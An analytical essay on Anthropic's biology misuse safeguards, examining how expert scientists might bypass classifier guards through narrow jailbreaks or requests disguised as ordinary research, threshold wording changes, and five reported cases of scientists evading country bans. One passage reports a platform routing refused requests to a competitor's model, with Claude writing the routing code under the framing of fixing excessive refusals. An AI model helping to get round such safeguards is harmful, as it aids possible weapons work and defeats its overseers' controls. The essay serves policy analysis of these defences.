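The 2025 argument that an attacker would need to ask dozens of questions over several weeks applies to people with basic technical training. A trained scientist could do most of a project alone and might need only one or two answers, which a narrow jailbreak could provide. A team designing a new kind of weapon might not need a jailbreak at all, since many of its questions would look like ordinary research. Anthropic didn't design its May 2025 safeguards for either case, and by 2026 its models were good enough at biology for this to matter.

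### How expertise changes the argument

In February 2026, Anthropic repeated its premise that non-experts would need persistent guidance, but it made no such claim about experts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat intelligence report it published that September, gives a reason for the focus on novices. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the safeguards mainly had to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic no longer feels able to give that assurance about its current models.

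That reasoning is Anthropic's own, but the idea that an expert needs fewer answers, and so could make do with a narrow jailbreak, is an inference from it. Suppose a project has ten steps, and both a novice and a scientist have a 5% chance at the hardest one. The novice has a 50% chance at each of the other nine, and the scientist has 99%. One good answer raises the chance at the hardest step to 50% for both. Each is then ten times as likely to finish, but the novice's chance of finishing rises from about 0.01% to 0.1%, while the scientist's rises from about 5% to 46%. The same answer therefore adds several hundred times as much risk when the scientist gets it.

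An expert can also discard wrong answers that would mislead a novice, so a jailbreak's breadth and the quality of its answers matter less when the attacker is an expert. The most relevant test result would be how long it takes to get one usable answer to one hard question.

This example probably overstates the danger, though. Scientists have other ways past a bottleneck, such as colleagues, journals and more time. If this scientist could have reached 40% at the hardest step by spending another month in the library, the model's answer would add about 9 percentage points instead of 41. Specialists are also much rarer than people with a science degree, so fewer of them are likely to want a weapon.

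The evidence on how much models help experts is mixed. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, describes information that "saves even experts substantial time" and a strong ability to combine knowledge from different fields. Saving experts time is less worrying than enabling them to do work they otherwise couldn't. But a weapons project crosses several fields, and an expert in one may be close to a novice in another. A model that supplies the missing knowledge could matter a great deal to someone who already has the rest.

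A lone scientist making a known weapon doesn't fit neatly into Anthropic's risk reports. One chapter covers known weapons and people with limited resources, and its case for the safeguards is about non-experts. The next covers new weapons and better-resourced groups. The scientist belongs in the first of these chapters by definition, but its argument about persistent guidance may not apply to them. If it doesn't, the safeguards depend on the guards blocking individual requests, and Anthropic has said it is less confident about reducing risk when brief help is enough.

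### New weapons and better-resourced attackers

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs. By February 2026 this had become a separate threat model, now usually called CB-2, which covers moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, that create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks such weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. It also thinks this is highly unlikely to happen, because someone with substantial resources would have to violate international agreements by trying to make such a weapon, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident.

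Anthropic compares the model's role in such a project to that of a team of world-class experts who help to generate hypotheses, design and iterate. That is sustained help, so the premise about duration may hold better here than it does for the lone scientist. The harder problem is recognizing the help as weapons work. A guard can learn what questions about a known weapon look like, but nobody can give it examples of a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and the research leading to one may closely resemble research toward a drug or vaccine. (This last step is inference, though Anthropic makes a similar point about its September cases.)

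In February, the only protection Anthropic listed against this threat was continued testing of what its models could do. It had not extended its safeguards to all the uses that might matter, and it worried that doing so would hold back beneficial research. It was also unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. It rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty", because the models weren't capable enough.

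The tests behind that judgment gave mixed results. On questions about creatively engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, against 0.14 for people with PhDs. It narrowly beat human experts on a set of difficult analytical problems, 0.615 to 0.573, and passed the upper threshold on three of six tasks in computational biology. The reassuring evidence came from people who worked with the models or read the results. Red-teamers agreed that the model made research faster and broader, but found that it didn't consistently produce new ideas and sometimes invented citations. In a trial where PhD-level experts wrote reports on novel biological workflows, some reviewers found some reports concerning, but no report concerned every reviewer.

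Anthropic hadn't yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to such a project. That makes a high score on an automated test hard to interpret. It also makes a reassuring human judgment hard to interpret, because a reviewer may not recognize the decisive contribution if nobody knows what it would be.

The most capable of these attackers may also avoid a public product's safeguards entirely by stealing the model. Anthropic's security measures are not meant to stop the best-equipped state hackers from doing this, and those hackers might help a state weapons program. Anthropic had removed some material from Opus 4.6's training data to limit its dangerous abilities, but acknowledged that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this by training the model further.

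### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

This threshold originally covered models that could "significantly help" such groups. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, saying the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The change in wording affects Anthropic's conclusion. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not give well-resourced groups meaningful help with new weapons. In the August 2026 risk report, as The Next Web describes it, Anthropic accepts that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been very hard to accept that and still deny that a model might have crossed the threshold. According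 to an account of the same report carried by Webull, Anthropic still rates the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

There is a reasonable case for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague enough that it could cover any tool that speeds up biology, including one that only finds papers and cleans up data. If weapons programs usually fail because they can't recruit a few rare specialists, a model that can do those specialists' work removes the main obstacle in a way that a tool for finding papers does not.

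But a model could also strengthen a program without replacing anyone. Suppose a team has four specialists and a model doubles what each can do. The team gains as much as it would from hiring four more, even though the model couldn't do any of their jobs alone. This gain might not count under a literal reading of the new threshold. Mowshowitz objects more generally that the new version covers only substitution and not the other ways a model could help. He considers substitution a reasonable main scenario, but not the only one worth watching.

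He also objects to how the rules change. The original idea was to agree in advance that if a model had a given capability, the company would take a given step. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He also thinks they should sometimes honor a threshold even when they believe a case shouldn't count. He now expects developers to modify thresholds that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to be cautious with an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses no threshold.

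Fable 5 fits the second half of that prediction, because Anthropic put much stricter biology safeguards on it without concluding that it had crossed the threshold for new weapons. This is better than concluding that a model had crossed the threshold and not adding stricter safeguards. But it means that outsiders can't use the threshold to predict much about what Anthropic will do, which they were supposed to be able to do. The timing of the revision looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the wording to allow a release.

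In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt seems justified, because the judgment on its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, had depended heavily on a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. A few experts can tell whether a model seems better than the last one, but they can easily miss an ability they don't think to look for.

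### Fable 5's wider filter

Anthropic widened its safeguards before any model crossed the threshold. It launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August it said this was mainly because of skilled attackers. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Sophisticated users know how to make dangerous work look like normal research, so a filter for bad intentions won't work well against them. Anthropic therefore blocked almost the whole subject.

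The Fable 5 guards use the same mechanism Anthropic used in 2025, a classifier trained on a written constitution, but draw the boundary in a different place. Anthropic describes requests as ranging from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research (work that could serve either purpose) in between. The guards are meant to catch both harmful and dual-use requests, plus a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but close to the line.

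In August, to narrow that margin, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. The 85% drop in requests passed to a weaker model is weak evidence of any change for specialists, since most people who ask about biology are not biologists, and a professional virologist may have noticed no difference. Virology, toxicology and molecular design were still excluded, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic gave a precise figure for the reduction in interruptions but said only that the new safeguards would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use research.

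The table compares this design with the one Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 and later described as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons-related tasks.

| | Opus 4, May 2025 | Fable 5, after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main attacker in mind | A novice making a known weapon | Also a skilled user who can disguise the purpose of the work |
| What the guards should catch | Help with particular weapons-related tasks | Harmful and dual-use research, with a safety margin |
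| What happens to a caught request | The guards block it | A weaker model usually handles it |
| Main cost | Some scientists get refusals | Professional biologists can't use the model for much of their work |
| Way around for legitimate users | Individually vetted exemptions | A verification program that gives access to other models |

The wider filter addresses only part of the objection about experts. Someone whose questions look like ordinary virology can no longer get Fable 5's help just by asking. But widening a filter doesn't necessarily make it harder to trick, and a scientist with a narrow jailbreak might still get the one answer they need. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by mid-June, but that is little evidence about the risk from narrow ones.

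The filter also depends on the replacement model being noticeably worse at dangerous work. The replacement was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Each improvement in the replacement makes the system less annoying for scientists and more useful to an attacker. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, but they allow more biology. One of the cases Anthropic published in September involved Opus 5.

### Five groups of scientists

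The biology chapter of Anthropic's September report describes five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Each case involved working scientists or the services that gave them access to Claude, and in each, people got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. The table leaves out the technical details.

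| Area of research | Who was involved | What the guards did |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Users of a platform serving dozens of researchers, with work planned at a military institute | Blocked the original requests, though Claude later helped edit related documents |
| Bird flu in mammals | A researcher at a credible institution, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Kept the work off the stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
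| The virus family that includes smallpox | A customer of a reseller, applying for a grant for a state-associated laboratory | Did not block Opus 5 from drafting the whole application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported program with medical aims | Mostly let the work through |
| Toxins | A researcher on a national research program | Mostly let the work through |

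Anthropic does not assert that any of these people meant harm, though the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) could easily suggest that they did. In each case the work had a respectable purpose. Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals can help health authorities recognize a dangerous strain early, but it can also produce such a strain. Research on how a virus escapes the immune system is useful both for weakening the virus and for preserving its ability to escape. The venom researcher wanted painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules in the collection could cause paralysis.

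The surrounding facts were more suspicious but not conclusive. One project named a military institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the substances were. But secrecy is common in national research programs, and scientists in a blocked country have an obvious reason to hide their location even if they only want a good AI model. Anthropic adds that the researchers might not know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

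Anthropic found the mosquito-borne virus case because a guard blocked a request. Staff reviewed it, found the combination of content and institution worrying, and investigated the platform behind it. A guard can therefore alert staff to suspicious work as well as withhold an answer, but it doesn't alert them to work it allows. Anthropic doesn't explain in the same detail how it found the other four cases, and its reasons for acting on them were partly about access. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on location, not a rule about biology.

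Anthropic banned the users it identified in all five cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the platform's case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that hid users' locations, and warned other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days. The platform sent sensitive requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. The platform's developer got Claude to write much of the code for this by describing the work as a fix for excessive refusals.

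### What the cases say about a safeguard built for novices

The bird flu case is the best evidence in the report that the original design works as Anthropic intended. The guards on the stronger models were robust enough that a persistent researcher settled for weaker models, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help with analyzing data and planning studies. The case also supports the concern about leaving weaker models without classifier guards, since the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them.

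Anthropic says its safeguards let the work in the venom and toxin cases through "by design", because their purpose is to keep novices from making known weapons, and this was expert research on new compounds. Nobody had to find a jailbreak. The three cases that the safeguards mostly allowed therefore support the worry about requests that look like ordinary research. They don't support the other worry, that an expert could use a narrow jailbreak to get one decisive answer. That worry is still an inference, since Anthropic describes no instance of it in biology.

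The grant application shows how little time a skilled user may need. Opus 5 produced the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans in about an hour. A grant application is far from an experiment, let alone a weapon, but it is a complete piece of professional work. A safeguard that relies on interrupting people over several weeks would have had little chance to interfere.

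Five cases are a poor basis for estimating how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and the people involved had all evaded its location rules. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search covered only places where Anthropic already expected trouble. A scientist with bad intentions in a country where Claude is available could ask the same questions as the venom researcher without breaking any location rule. Anthropic reads the cases as evidence that states of concern are using Claude for dual-use research, not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

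### Checking the person instead of the question

Anthropic concluded from the last two cases that a classifier can't both allow beneficial research and prevent harm when the same request serves either purpose. It now believes the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. Vetting has become one of the main safeguards for advanced biology, whereas in 2025 vetted exemptions were a convenience for a small group whose work happened to trigger the guards.

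The new route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic calls more permissive for biology. Since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, a verified scientist can in principle get the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block for the public. Earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered research projects up to $50,000 in credits, but biology and chemistry projects still faced restrictions. OpenAI has a similar program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, but it is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

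Vetting users has advantages over screening their questions. A company can look at a user's employer and their laboratory's safety controls, which don't appear in a chat message. If it keeps records, it can also connect everything a verified user asks over several months. Anthropic argues that safe access will require signals about accounts and institutions, as well as enough stored data to identify misuse. The platform in the first case had used a service that keeps no customer data, which hid what its users were asking.

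But a credential shows that someone is a scientist, and the people in these cases were scientists. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution. If Anthropic had looked only at qualifications, it might have approved several of them and would have had to rely on its country rules to keep them out. Those rules exclude many harmless researchers, and determined users get around them. Verification should work better against an impostor or a lone scientist with a worrying record than against a government that can give its researchers real jobs, real laboratories and an honest belief that they are working on a vaccine.
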